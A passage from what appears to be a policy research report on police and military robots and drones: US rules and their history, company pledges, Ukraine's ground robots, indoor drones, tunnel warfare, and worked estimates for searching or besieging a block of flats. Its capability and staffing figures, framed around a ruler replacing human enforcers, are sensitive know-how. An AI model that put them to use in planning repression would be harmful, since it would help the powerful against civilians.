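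San Francisco police have since made little use of ground robots. The San Francisco Police Department's *AB 481 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that the department still had 17 and used them outside training only seven times in 2025. All seven deployments involved small robots that officers throw into a building to see and hear what is inside. The department has come to use drones far more, with 98 drones and about 1,122 recorded deployments, including training. It has no armed drones or vehicles and says it does not intend to acquire any.

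The San Francisco Police Department's draft order on drones, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), would forbid using them "as a force option". That would rule out less-lethal weapons too, making the rule for the city's drones stricter than the one for its ground robots. The draft would still allow drones in almost any situation where an officer might go. The Police Commission, which oversees the department, resisted approving the order because of its surveillance provisions (48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026)).

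### Would armed robots save lives?

Police have a strong argument that armed robots can protect officers. In Dallas, five officers were already dead or dying, and an assault down the hallway could have killed more. Some supporters of San Francisco's first policy argued that robots could also save suspects. Officers often shoot because they fear for their lives. An operator in another room doesn't have that fear, so he can wait longer or try a less-lethal weapon that might fail.

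This argument also makes killing by robot harder to justify. If the machine keeps officers out of danger, they lose their usual reason for shooting. The geographer Ian Shaw asked whether Johnson posed an imminent threat when the charge went off (Shaw, in *Empire in an age of robots and drones*). Brown said Johnson was determined to hurt more officers and would have done so. That is a reasonable answer about a man who had just killed five people, but it depends on what he would have done next, and reporters never got the transcripts that might help to show that.

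EFF opposes all armed police robots, including remotely controlled and less-lethal ones. It argues that an operator looking at a screen usually knows less about a changing situation than an officer who is there, and may feel less empathy for the target. It also warns that hackers could take over the machine, and that if a robot with some autonomy wrongly killed someone, the police and the manufacturer could each blame the other. EFF's main fear is mission creep, in which police acquire a tool for extreme cases and end up using it in ordinary ones. Its examples include devices that imitate mobile-phone masts, which the military developed for battlefields. American police later used one to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food.

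San Francisco's unarmed drones support the point about mission creep. The board's 2024 policy authorised them for car chases, active criminal investigations and other listed purposes, but not for patrol. The San Francisco Public Defender's *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026) notes that deployments rose from roughly 350 to more than 1,100 in under a year, and that the later total included patrols. The board approved the department's report on these flights only afterwards. The Public Defender represents people the police arrest and so is not a neutral source, but the department itself lists patrol among the uses. Armed robots might spread more slowly, since an injury attracts more attention than a flight. Blair expected other departments to follow Dallas's example, but they don't seem to have done so.

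EFF objects that force becomes "less emotionally and physically burdensome" at a distance, as its policy analyst Matthew Guariglia told 404 Media for *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*. A ruler who worries about defection might see this as an advantage, because some people who would refuse to hit a protester may agree to press a button. The effect is plausible, but Dallas and San Francisco provide no measure of it.

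### What the law forbids

Since 2018, federal law has prohibited flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon unless the FAA authorises it. According to *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools* (Magill, 2025), a dangerous weapon is one used for, or "readily capable of", causing death or serious injury. That clearly covers a gun or a bomb, but manufacturers can argue that it doesn't cover pepper spray. Tasers are harder to classify because their makers sell them as an alternative to killing, but EFF cites a USA Today count of more than 500 deaths since 2010 in cases where police used them.

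The ban also doesn't apply inside a school, which isn't part of the airspace the FAA regulates. It doesn't cover ground robots either, so it would not have affected the plan in Dallas. In most of the country, the ordinary rules for police use of deadly force would still govern a similar plan today.

Some states have gone further. Virginia forbids its state and local agencies to deploy weaponised drones, with a narrow exception for a coastal launch site. North Dakota bans only lethal weapons on police drones, which leaves tear gas, Tasers and rubber bullets legal. The sponsor of its 2015 law wanted to ban all weapons, but a police association lobbied for a narrower ban. No North Dakota police force is known to have armed a drone since then.

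Attempts to pass broader bans have often included exceptions for police or met police opposition. A Massachusetts bill would exempt police bomb squads, while a Montana bill would apply even to local police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. In 2024 California's legislature passed a ban on robots equipped with weapons, with no exception for police, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He wrote that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects into the open with less-lethal force (Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024)). In 2011 police in Tennessee used a robot to fire tear gas at a suspect's mobile home, which then burned down. The suspect escaped unhurt.

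Congress is considering whether to loosen the federal rule. The De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026 would set up an FAA programme to test drones with weapons such as Tasers in emergencies like active shootings and hostage-taking. Tactical police teams would get a faster way to apply for permission. The office of Senator Jim Justice, who introduced the bill, says the drones would protect officers, hostages, bystanders and suspects. A Republican and a Democrat sponsor the House version. Police would have little need for the bill if existing law clearly allowed them to fly Taser drones.

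EFF's *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) says that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. That is an overstatement for drones with lethal weapons, but it is close to true for ground robots and for less-lethal weapons used indoors.

### Companies and police move towards weapons

In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon proposed stationing remotely operated Taser drones in schools. Its ethics board had voted against the project. Axon paused the work within days after a public outcry, but most of the board resigned anyway.

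A Texas company, Campus Guardian Angel, has taken up the idea of protecting schools with drones. It would keep the drones inside a school, and pilots at its headquarters would use them to attack a gunman with irritant spray or flash-bang grenades, or by ramming him. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, told Magill that most deaths in school shootings happen in the first 120 seconds, before police can usually arrive. If the gunman shut himself in a room, the drones would guard the door until officers came to open it. A bill before the Texas legislature in 2025 would have let schools use such drones instead of the armed guards that state law requires.

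EFF reported in June 2026 that the company planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools that autumn. EFF doubts that a small drone would stop a real gunman, because the demonstrations it has seen mostly involve crashing drones into motionless dummies. A gunman shooting at a drone could also hit children fleeing behind it. The drones might still save lives by distracting the gunman for a minute, but only a realistic test could show whether they would.

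Axon's partner Skydio, which promised in 2020 to keep weapons off its drones, has also softened its position. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said that the company had "gotten some things wrong" and that people risking their lives should decide how to use its products. He was answering a question about the military, and EFF infers that the same would apply to police. But the change supports a warning in Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) that a company's terms of service cannot replace a law.

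Police in New Orleans, who buy Skydio drones, changed their rules twice in less than two weeks in the summer of 2026. Their 2024 drone manual banned all weapons, and in April 2026 a police captain told the city council that the drones in the French Quarter were unarmed. A version of the manual dated 21 June allowed armed drones with the police superintendent's written approval. Three days later the council voted four to three to spend $250,000 on expanding the drone programme.

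A local activist group, Eye on Surveillance, noticed the new wording and started calling council members. On 30 June the manual disappeared from the police website, and the version dated 1 July banned weapons again. The police told 404 Media that the June text was an early draft and that they would not arm drones. They didn't explain how the draft was published, so it is unclear whether anyone intended to arm drones.

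### Law, politics and demand

Technical limits are only a small part of the reason American police drones and robots remain unarmed. The Pentagon had given local police 451 bomb-disposal robots by 2016, according to a Reuters count cited by MuckRock, and the Dallas team needed less than half an hour to turn such a robot into a weapon. Better sensors and more autonomy would make armed machines more useful, but police departments could already arm remotely operated ones.

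Federal law is a real barrier to putting guns or explosives on drones. For less-lethal weapons and ground robots, restraint comes mostly from local policies, company decisions and fear of public outcry. These have worked so far, but five supervisors could reverse a policy in a week, and a police department could rewrite its own manual in days. AB 481 helps mainly by making the decision public, which gives opponents time to organise before the police get the weapon.

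Police may also have had little need for armed robots. American officers already carry guns, and departments rarely have trouble finding someone willing to use force against a dangerous suspect. Robots appeal to them mainly because they keep officers safe. A ruler who expected his police to refuse orders would have a much stronger reason to arm his machines. If he also controlled the legislature and the courts, none of the American rules would stop him.

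## Four-legged and tracked robots on the ground

Ground robots can keep watch longer than drones, because hovering drains a battery in minutes while a robot standing still can last most of a day. They can also carry heavier loads and physically block someone's way. Quadrupeds, four-legged robots often called robot dogs, can climb stairs, and those with an arm can open doors. Most other uncrewed ground vehicles run on wheels or tracks, which are simpler and cheaper than legs but worse on broken ground.

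### What three quadrupeds can do

Spot, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, is the four-legged robot best known from police work. Another American company, Ghost Robotics, makes the heavier Vision 60, largely for armed forces. The Chinese company Unitree makes the B2. The performance figures below come from Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications*, Ghost Robotics' *Versatility in Motion* and Unitree's product page. Since the makers published these figures themselves, they probably reflect performance in good conditions.

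| | Spot | Vision 60 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 34 kg | 51 kg | 60 kg |
| Walking time per charge | About 90 minutes | 3.15 hours | Over 5 hours, or over 4 with a 20 kg load |
| Top speed | 1.6 m/s | 2.4 m/s | Over 6 m/s in special configurations |
| Load while walking | 20 kg | 10 kg | Over 40 kg |
| Price | $74,000 | About £225,000 with a two-year warranty | $76,900 to $94,600 |

The price for Spot comes from WABC's *Mayor Adams and NYPD roll out high-tech crimefighting tools in Times Square* (2023), and the price range for the B2 comes from *Unitree B2 Industrial Quadruped Robot*, a page by the American reseller RobotLAB. The Vision 60 figure is half of what Britain's Ministry of Defence paid for two, according to Scott's *UK StratCom buys V60 ‘robotic dogs’*. Extras and support can cost far more than the robot. StateScoop reports that New York paid $750,000 for two Spots.

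Spot moves at a brisk walking pace, so almost anyone could outrun it. The B2 could catch most people at its top speed, but Unitree says it limits the speed in practice for safety.

The Vision 60 can keep its sensors and radio on for 21 hours if it stands still, and takes about three hours to recharge. Eight robots could cover seven posts around the clock, if we ignore the walk to the charger. In the earlier example, one continuous watch required three drones. The robots lose most of this advantage when they walk, because keeping one constantly on patrol takes two Vision 60s or three Spots.

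Software can handle much of a routine patrol. The Vision 60 can repeat a recorded route and avoid obstacles, so no one needs to steer it through a guard's nightly round.

Handling objects is a bigger problem. The arm described in RoboticsTomorrow's *Ghost Robotics® Unveils New Manipulator Arm for the Vision 60 Q-UGV®* (2025) can open doors but can hold only 3.75 kg at half its reach. It also weighs 10.6 kg, slightly more than the robot's listed payload, so a Vision 60 with an arm can probably carry little else.

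### Police robots in America

New York's police leased a Spot in 2020 and called it Digidog. They used it in a public housing building in 2021 and cancelled the contract that spring because of a backlash from civil-liberties groups, City & State (2023) reports. According to CBS News, a police official blamed public anger about militarised policing and the treatment of poor neighbourhoods. Mayor Eric Adams brought the robot back in April 2023. The NYPD's policy *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) still covers Digidog as a tactical robot.

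Los Angeles had the same argument before its police got a robot. In May 2023 the city council voted eight to four to accept a Spot worth about $278,000 from a police charity. The council wanted reports on its use every three months. The police promised not to arm it and to use it only in dangerous incidents, such as those involving barricaded gunmen.

On 6 March 2024 a man in Barnstable, Massachusetts, fired a rifle at officers and barricaded himself in a house. State troopers sent in two small tracked robots and a Spot named Roscoe to find him, according to the Massachusetts State Police's *MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (2024). The man knocked Roscoe over and shot it three times, and the operators lost contact with it. Police then pumped in tear gas and he surrendered, CBS News reports. Boston Dynamics told WBUR (2024) that nobody had shot a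 Spot before.

The state police argued that Roscoe may have kept an officer out of a gunfight, which seems fair. The robot found the man, but it could not make him leave the house, and officers still had to arrest him.

Robots on routine patrol have been less useful. In September 2023 New York's police began testing the K5, a wheeled robot about as tall as a short adult, in the Times Square subway station. It couldn't climb stairs and officers had to accompany it, and the police withdrew it within five months. In 2017 another K5 had rolled down steps into a fountain in Washington. In 2019 a woman in Huntington Park, California, pressed the emergency button on a third to report a fight, but the button did not connect her to the police.

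### Patrols in China

Chinese police have put many more kinds of robot on the street. A quadruped made by the Chinese company Nexwise can fire a net over a suspect. Tay (2026), in *How to catch a baddie*, reports that 30 cities in nine provinces have bought it, and that places including the city of Zhuhai use it to patrol streets. Tay was in China on a programme organised by a Chinese public-diplomacy association, and the description of the robot probably comes largely from its maker.

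It is also unclear how autonomous the robot is. In Tay's account, it responds by itself to more than 200 situations and fires the net when somebody raises a knife in front of it. Feng (2026), in *Chinese firms showcase robots’ potential in aviation, security and military applications*, reports the company's description of real operations: the robot identifies the target, the net launcher works by remote control from five to ten metres away, and "on-site handling by personnel" follows. The net is the closest any of these machines comes to restraining a person, but somebody still has to approach the suspect, get him out of the net and handcuff him.

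Other Chinese robots work beside officers. People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a robot in Hangzhou that directs cars on one side of a junction while a policeman works on the other. In the south-western city of Pu'er, a robot dog and a humanoid joined a police dog on patrol (Xinhua, *Police dog meets its robot teammates*, 2026). Both reports come from state media and serve partly as publicity. Zhao's *Robotic dog plays officer* (2026) reports that exhibitors at a police equipment fair in September 2026 presented a quadruped that would enter dangerous places ahead of officers and work with drones.

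These robots may well make people feel watched, which is useful to a government that relies on deterrence. But there is no good public evidence that patrols by robots alone reduce crime or protest, and the robots' effect is hard to separate from that of the police beside them.

### Six makers promise not to arm their robots

In October 2022 six companies pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible, but said they did not object to technologies that governments already used for defence and policing.

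Ghost Robotics did not sign, and had already worked with a weapons company on a Vision 60 that carried a rifle (TechEBlog, *Ghost Robotics Sword International Sniper Rifle Robot*). American marines later evaluated Vision 60s with remotely operated guns, and in 2024 the US Army sent an armed one to Saudi Arabia for trials against drones. Scott reports that Britain bought its two Vision 60s for experiments under a project called Tactical Weaponised UGV.

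China's army showed a quadruped with a rifle on its back during an exercise in Cambodia in May 2024. The robot closely resembled a Unitree model, although Unitree has said it doesn't sell to the military. American marines tested a rocket launcher on a small Unitree quadruped in 2023. These trials and demonstrations provide little evidence of how effective armed quadrupeds would be in combat or crowd control.

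None of the six companies appears to have sold an armed robot, so they may all have kept the narrowest part of their pledge. Preventing customers from arming robots is much harder for a company that sells many of them. Unitree sold 33,294 quadrupeds between 2023 and 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Its B2 page asks users not to make "dangerous modifications", but this request is unlikely to stop an army. Boston Dynamics forbids armed use in its terms of sale, and it sells fewer robots, to customers it can more easily check. A government that wanted armed quadrupeds could buy them from a company that never signed the pledge.

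### Ukraine's robots take positions

Ukraine has by far the most experience with ground robots in combat. Most of its machines run on wheels or tracks and carry supplies to the front or wounded soldiers away from it. These machines can carry 200 to 700 kg, according to *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026). Colonel Anatolii Kulykivskyi, quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said ground robots handled 70 percent of one brigade's front-line logistics.

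The number of missions has risen quickly. Varenikova's *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same* gives 2,900 for November 2025 and more than 9,000 for March 2026, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives more than 25,000 for August 2026. All three figures probably include supply runs, although Varenikova describes hers as armed missions.

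Robots have also attacked Russian positions without soldiers beside them. Ukraine's Khartia brigade announced its first fully robotic operation in December 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones*. An account of what seems to be the same attack, cited by 404 Media, mentions 50 aerial drones as well as the ground robots. After the attack, the brigade sent people to secure the position.

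In the summer of 2025 another unit drove several robots carrying explosives towards a trench in the Kharkiv region. Varenikova writes that an aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, one robot exploded at the position and the others waited nearby. Two Russian soldiers came out and surrendered. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that unmanned machines alone had taken a position for the first time in the war.

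A robot attack in February 2026 destroyed a school in Kupiansk that Russian troops were using and killed at least nine of them. The operators worked from a city far behind the front. Khomenko, in *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots, Video*, describes what may be the same operation and quotes the unit as saying that it involved "dozens" of its members, including planners, operators, engineers, mechanics and communications specialists. Using dozens of people to defeat about ten makes sense for an army that wants to keep its soldiers alive, but it doesn't help a ruler who wants to depend on fewer people.

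Even a supply run can take two crews. Indyukhova watched soldiers send off a robot driven by a pilot 40 km away, while a second crew at another command post watched over it with a drone. Halfway there, an enemy drone forced the robot to stop, and about an hour later the robot was hit and caught fire.

Holding ground has been harder than attacking it. Most robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them, according to Varenikova, and soldiers then have to hold the trench or at least change the batteries. But Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps said a robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days in 2025, though soldiers had to service and reload it about every two days.

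### Losses, lost links and the number of people

Jamming, bad weather and hills can cut the radio link to a ground robot. A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming but limits the robot's range and can snap. Ground robots also have trouble crossing rough terrain. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) gives these problems as reasons why robots will mostly support infantry for now. It adds that few can drive themselves, so they do not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs.

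Enemy drones have also reduced how long the robots last. A company commander told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions. By August 2026, robots near Kupiansk were lasting three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*. The commander she cites blames mines and FPV drones, which are small explosive drones that a pilot steers through their cameras.

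If robots everywhere lasted 3.5 missions, 25,000 missions a month would use up about 86,000 robots a year. Ukraine planned to contract at least 50,000 in 2026. Many sectors are presumably less deadly than Kupiansk, but losses can still quickly exceed production. A manufacturer told CEPA, an American think tank, that replacing most soldiers in front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year, though manufacturers have an obvious interest in a high number.

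Russia has also lost many ground robots, though the number is uncertain. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 in 2026, while its General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*).

Attacks in autumn 2026 had mixed results. In the Donbas, robots broke into Russian lines and cleared the way for infantry, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026). In another attack, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots forward with no soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) thinks the next 28 might get through because Ukraine is building so many.

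A government facing protesters would lose far fewer machines, since a crowd seldom has explosive drones or mines. Its operators could also use the city's mobile network and park the robots near a charger. But Ukraine uses its robots against people it is free to kill, usually from a distance. A police robot in a crowd would have to tell people apart, and anyone could walk up and push it over.

### Which tasks still need people

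Of the enforcers' tasks listed earlier, being present is the one where ground robots most clearly improve on drones. A quadruped can stand outside a courthouse all day in plain view and give warnings through a loudspeaker. It can also patrol a prison corridor and look into the cells, which covers part of guarding. Larger tracked machines could carry more tear gas than a drone can lift, or fire from a steadier platform, but drones already provide some force from a distance.

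Blocking a street is less promising. Blocking one 10 metres wide would take a line of about 18 Vision 60s, costing £4 million at the British price. Each robot is under 70 cm high and weighs less than most adults, so people could climb over the line or carry the robots away. A heavy tracked vehicle would be harder to move, but a parked lorry could block the street in the same way.

People still do most searching, because a robot that can open a door and film the room can't go through somebody's pockets. Ukraine's robots can transport a wounded soldier, but he has to climb aboard or have somebody lift him. Somebody would also have to lift a prisoner who refused to walk, and no quadruped or tracked robot in police service can reliably hold and handcuff someone who resists.

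In the example of the banned march, robots could surround the 200 people who sat down and linked arms, and watch them all night. The government would still need officers to pull the protesters apart and carry them to the vans.

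## Buildings, dense streets and tunnels

A drone can follow marchers home as far as the front door. But most of what a government might then want to find, such as a fugitive, a meeting or a printing press, is indoors, where drones work much less well than they do over a public square.

### Why drones weaken among walls

A remote pilot steers by radio, and walls absorb radio waves. ITU's *Prediction of building entry loss* (2023), a standard from the UN's telecommunications agency, estimates how much a signal weakens on its way into a building. For a horizontal path at a frequency of f gigahertz, the median loss in decibels is

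L = r + s log₁₀ f + t (log₁₀ f)²

where r, s and t depend on the type of building. At 2.4 gigahertz, a frequency many small drones use, L is about 14 decibels for a traditional building and 28 for a thermally efficient one, which often has metal-coated windows or foil-backed panels. About 1/26 of the signal's power gets into the first building and 1/670 into the second.

The Xtender, an indoor drone made by the Israeli company Xtend, has a radio range of up to 2 km, according to Roukoz, in *LANDEURO 2025*. Because radio power falls with the square of distance in open air, those losses would cut the range to about 400 metres for the traditional building and 80 metres for the efficient one. At half of all indoor positions, the range would be even shorter. *Experimental Analysis and Modeling of Penetration Loss for Building Materials* (2024) reports losses of about 13 to 27 decibels through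 concrete alone, so a couple of concrete floors between pilot and drone could easily cut the link.

Satellite navigation becomes less reliable near tall buildings, even outdoors. A receiver works out its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites. *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (Ahmed, Ballal and colleagues, 2026) explains that tall buildings block some signals and reflect others. A signal that arrives only by reflection has travelled further, so the satellite seems farther away than it is. *3D LiDAR Aided GNSS NLOS Mitigation in Urban Canyons* (2021) reports an average error of about 31 metres for an ordinary receiver in one dense urban area, which could put a drone outside the wrong building. Correcting for the buildings with a laser scanner reduced the error to 13 metres.

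Indoor drones therefore navigate with cameras or laser scanners, which have trouble with household clutter. Leica Geosystems' *BLK2FLY TECH SPECS* warns that the company's mapping drone can't detect cables thinner than 5 mm and might miss glossy, transparent or dark surfaces. The drone's collision avoidance keeps it 1.3 metres from obstacles indoors, so a pilot would have to switch off this feature to fly through an ordinary doorway.

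A drone small enough to fit through a doorway also has a small battery. The Xtender weighs 1.2 kg and flies for about 10 minutes. BRINC says its 1.5 kg police drone, the Lemur 2, flies for 20 minutes and can operate in light but not heavy rain.

Bystanders also make drones harder to use. In Israel Hayom's *The tunnel war* (2025), Israeli drone operators in the Gazan city of Khan Younis describe finding armed men and sometimes dropping grenades on them. Their team leader said the area was almost empty of civilians. In an inhabited block of flats, nearly everyone a drone encounters lives there, and tear gas in the stairwell would reach all of them.

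### What indoor drones do now

Police tactical teams mostly use indoor drones to look around before officers go in. Police Magazine's *First Look* (2023) describes one such drone, the Lemur 2, which has a glass breaker on its nose for entering through windows. It also has a microphone and a loudspeaker that people can hear through a closed door, so a negotiator can talk to somebody inside. Once inside, it can land and keep watching for up to six hours.

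Motorola Solutions, BRINC's partner, also lists door breaching among the drone's features, so a closed door doesn't always stop it. But a 1.5 kg machine can't push very hard, and a good lock or a wardrobe behind the door would probably be enough to keep it out.

In June 2026, sheriff's officials in Sacramento County, California, said that a drone carrying a magnet had disarmed a suspect during a tactical operation (*California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026)). This is a small exception to the rule that drones can't take things from people. In Washington state that August, deputies used a drone to see the conditions around a burning house, but still had to pull a man out themselves (*Drone Video Shows Wash. Deputies Pull Man from Burning House* (2026)).

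Xtend supplies the Israeli army with indoor drones that it says a pilot can fly from 9,000 km away (Cyprus Mail, *Israeli startups make global plans after key role in war*, 2025). The pilot would still need a radio relay near the building. The Lanius, a drone from the Israeli arms company Elbit, finds doors and windows it can fly through and explodes near its target. Elbit says a person must approve each attack, according to the defence publisher Janes. The drone can operate inside for about seven minutes (Defense Update). In one scene of Elbit's promotional video, a Lanius lands near a closed door, which it cannot open, and waits for a man to come through.

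Modern War Institute's *A Case Study on Integrating Tactical Drones* describes another Israeli drone, the Wolverine, which has a robotic arm. The drone can carry a radar that detects living people through walls, and it can place an explosive charge to break down a door. The explosion may also hurt whoever is behind the door, which is a problem for police who want a suspect alive. Once the door is down, somebody still has to look inside the wardrobes, check who the residents are and lead the suspect out.

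### The Subterranean Challenge

Between 2018 and 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge, a contest to improve robots that search tunnels, underground city spaces and caves. In the final, in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, eight teams each had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including backpacks, phones and heated mannequins that stood in for survivors. A find counted only if the team reported the object's location to within five metres. One person per team could supervise the robots, over radio links that often failed.

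Two teams scored 23 out of 40, and CERBERUS beat the Australian team CSIRO Data61 because it reported its last object slightly earlier. The next team scored 18, and the bottom two scored 2 each. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) shows that four walking robots found all 23 of CERBERUS's objects. CERBERUS launched a drone with 18 minutes left, but the drone began exploring the space above the starting area and a pilot had to land it.

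A software oversight caused that failure, so it is weak evidence about drones in general. *The MRS UAV System* (2020) reports that in an earlier round a drone flew up to 100 metres in 200 seconds through an unfinished nuclear power plant it had never seen before. But the walking robots could keep going for most of the hour, and every team that DARPA funded brought at least one to the final, according to *ArtPlanner* (2023). Mixing types of robot did not guarantee success. Team CoSTAR took three wheeled robots, three walking robots and two drones, had hardware failures in the last round (*An Addendum to NeBula* (2025)), and scored 13.

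The CERBERUS team was also limited by how much its supervisor could handle. One robot sent him 30 reports of carbon dioxide within five minutes. He had to check these while directing the other robots, and the team scored nothing for 18 minutes. In a practice run, a robot stopped at the top of a staircase because its sensor couldn't detect the bottom, and he had to order it to go down. Mannequins stood in for people, so no one was trying to avoid being found.

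Controlling indoor robots has become easier since then. With Xtend's software, an operator can click on an opening on the screen and the drone flies through it by itself, according to The Robot Report. Army Recognition's *Xtend's Honey Badger drone uses artificial intelligence to fly into buildings* describes a newer model that lets one operator run several drones, linked by radio. Lemur 2 drones can also relay each other's signals, as the radio relays that robots dropped behind them did in the DARPA contest (*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022)). Police and armies can now buy much of what research teams had to build in 2021, though short battery life is still a problem.

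### Robots in Gaza's tunnels

Hamas's tunnels under Gaza are the hardest test so far. John Spencer of the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, writes that they run for 350 to 450 miles and have more than 5,000 shafts. *Subterranean Operations* (Andrews, 2025), a study for the US Army, describes how Israeli forces investigate a tunnel. Soldiers secure the area around the shaft, specialists deal with explosives, and a team lowers cameras. Robots and dogs then go in, and soldiers may follow to search for hostages, capture Hamas leaders or gather intelligence.

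The robots reduce the danger underground, but soldiers still have to find and hold the tunnel entrance. A booby-trapped entrance killed five soldiers in November 2023.

Spencer writes that equipment that depends on satellites or a clear line of sight, including drones, is useless underground, but the Modern War Institute's case study concludes that small quadcopters were the cheapest and most effective way to explore the tunnels. The accounts probably differ because ordinary drones lose their link, while models with guarded rotors and relays can keep flying. Soldiers also struggled to keep the drones charged because they could carry only so many batteries.

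Fighters can still use a tunnel after it has been explored. In late April 2025, after a year and a half of war, Israeli media reported that the army had destroyed only a quarter of the tunnels. The army had tried pumping in seawater, but an officer told Spencer that one small tunnel took two weeks to fill before the fighters came up. The work was still "a lot of trial and error" in February 2026, according to Israel Hayom's *Beneath Gaza Israel's war with Hamas has only begun* (2026).

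In Khan Younis, an Israeli division began sending soldiers into tunnels that nobody had cleared while other troops attacked above ground. Israel had prepared for underground warfare more than almost any other country, yet it ended up sending more soldiers into them. Police would find a metro or a cellar much easier, because they would have the plans and meet fewer bombs.

### Searching one block of flats

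Suppose police are looking for one man in a ten-storey block with eight flats on each floor. Each flat has a front door, five rooms and four interior doors, which makes 80 front doors, 320 interior doors and 400 rooms. The other assumptions are:

- A drone flies for 10 minutes, half of which goes on getting in and out and on a safety reserve.
- Searching a flat takes two and a half minutes. At the speed of the drone in the nuclear plant, that allows 75 metres of flying.
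- Changing the battery takes 2 minutes and recharging it takes 45.

If every door is open, each flight covers two flats, so the whole block takes 40 flights. At 12 minutes per flight, one pilot would need eight hours and four pilots would need two. Each of the four drones would need five batteries to keep flying, or 20 in total. One operator might run all four drones. Xtend's chief executive says its operators manage teams of three to five machines (*Teams Of IDF Drones Work Together In Gaza Combat Missions*, a Forbes article reposted by Salisbury CND). An operator running four drones would be checking four flats at once and could fall behind, as the CERBERUS supervisor did.

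Some doors will be closed. Suppose the police order everyone in the 80 flats to open their doors and come downstairs, and nine households in ten obey. Drones can search those 72 flats in 36 flights, which takes about seven pilot-hours. Drones could enter the other eight flats by breaking windows, but they might then find 32 closed interior doors.

If two officers need 10 minutes to get into a flat and search it properly, the eight flats take them 80 minutes, or just under three officer-hours. Searching all 80 flats that way would take about 27 officer-hours. The drones cut total staff time to about 10 hours, and the time officers spend entering and searching flats by nine tenths. But the man is probably in one of the eight flats that officers still have to search, though he could be in a cupboard in one of the other 72, where the drones would miss him.

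### Waiting outside

A government could decide not to go in at all. It could watch the exits, cut off water and electricity, and wait.

Israel did something like this in Rafah, in southern Gaza, after the ceasefire of October 2025. Its troops had trapped about 100 Hamas fighters in tunnels there, according to All Israel News' *IDF kills Rafah battalion commander & son of Hamas official*. Supplies stopped reaching them. A captured fighter said that those who tried to escape were looking for food and water, and aircraft killed some of them as they surfaced (Ynetnews' *Surrounded and out of supplies*). The siege was effective but slow. After about two and a half months, the army estimated that several dozen fighters were still in the besieged area (Ynetnews' *The terrorist diaries*). The siege also needed infantry throughout, to search the ruins and arrest people who came out. Andrews writes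 that in 2022 Ukrainian troops in the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol held out for almost three months against a Russian force perhaps five to eight times larger.

Watching many buildings is feasible. By the earlier figures, keeping one drone on each of two sides of a block takes six drones and more than eight pilots, so 100 blocks would take 600 drones and about 840 pilots. Cameras fixed opposite the doors would do the same job with hardly any pilots. The government would still need people to catch whoever came out.

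The greater harm is to the residents. Besieging 100 blocks of 200 people each would cut off 20,000 residents, nearly all of them neighbours of the people the government wants. Some would hand over a fugitive to get their water back, which would spare the police a search. Others would conclude, like the people of Kherson, that obedience didn't protect them. ACLED's *Gaza after two years* finds that restricting aid to Gaza made civilians suffer more without forcing Hamas to surrender. Shanghai's lockdown kept a whole city indoors, but staff had to help deliver food, and the city's output in the second quarter of 2022 was nearly 14 percent lower than a year before.

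If a government is looking for a single fugitive and can wait, it is easier to leave the building alone and use metro cameras to find him when he goes out. This works less well against people who organise indoors and do nothing suspicious outside. Hamas sent handwritten orders by courier, often an older, unarmed man, so that Israel could not intercept them. Dissidents could similarly pass notes on a staircase, and a camera at the entrance would record only neighbours coming home.

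A siege is also useless against a strike, because it keeps people at home, where strikers already are. On 24 March 2021, people across Myanmar protested against the army's coup by shutting their shops and staying indoors, which left soldiers with no crowd to disperse. Before another strike in February 2022, the army arrested shopkeepers who had announced plans to close.

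## Arrest, transport and custody

A government that wants to imprison someone rather than kill him has to capture him alive, move him, and keep him alive for as long as it holds him. This makes custody the hardest case for the claim that cheap machines could be enough. The table covers one person's case, from the search for him to his meals in a cell.

| Step | What machines have done | What still takes hands |
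|---|---|---|
| Find | Cameras have picked wanted people out of crowds | Little, unless he hides indoors |
| Stop | Gates have shut and drones have given orders; a Chinese quadruped can fire a net | Catching someone who runs or ignores the order |
| Search | Scanners find objects; soldiers have taken off their own gear in front of an armed robot | Searching someone who won't undress or empty his pockets |
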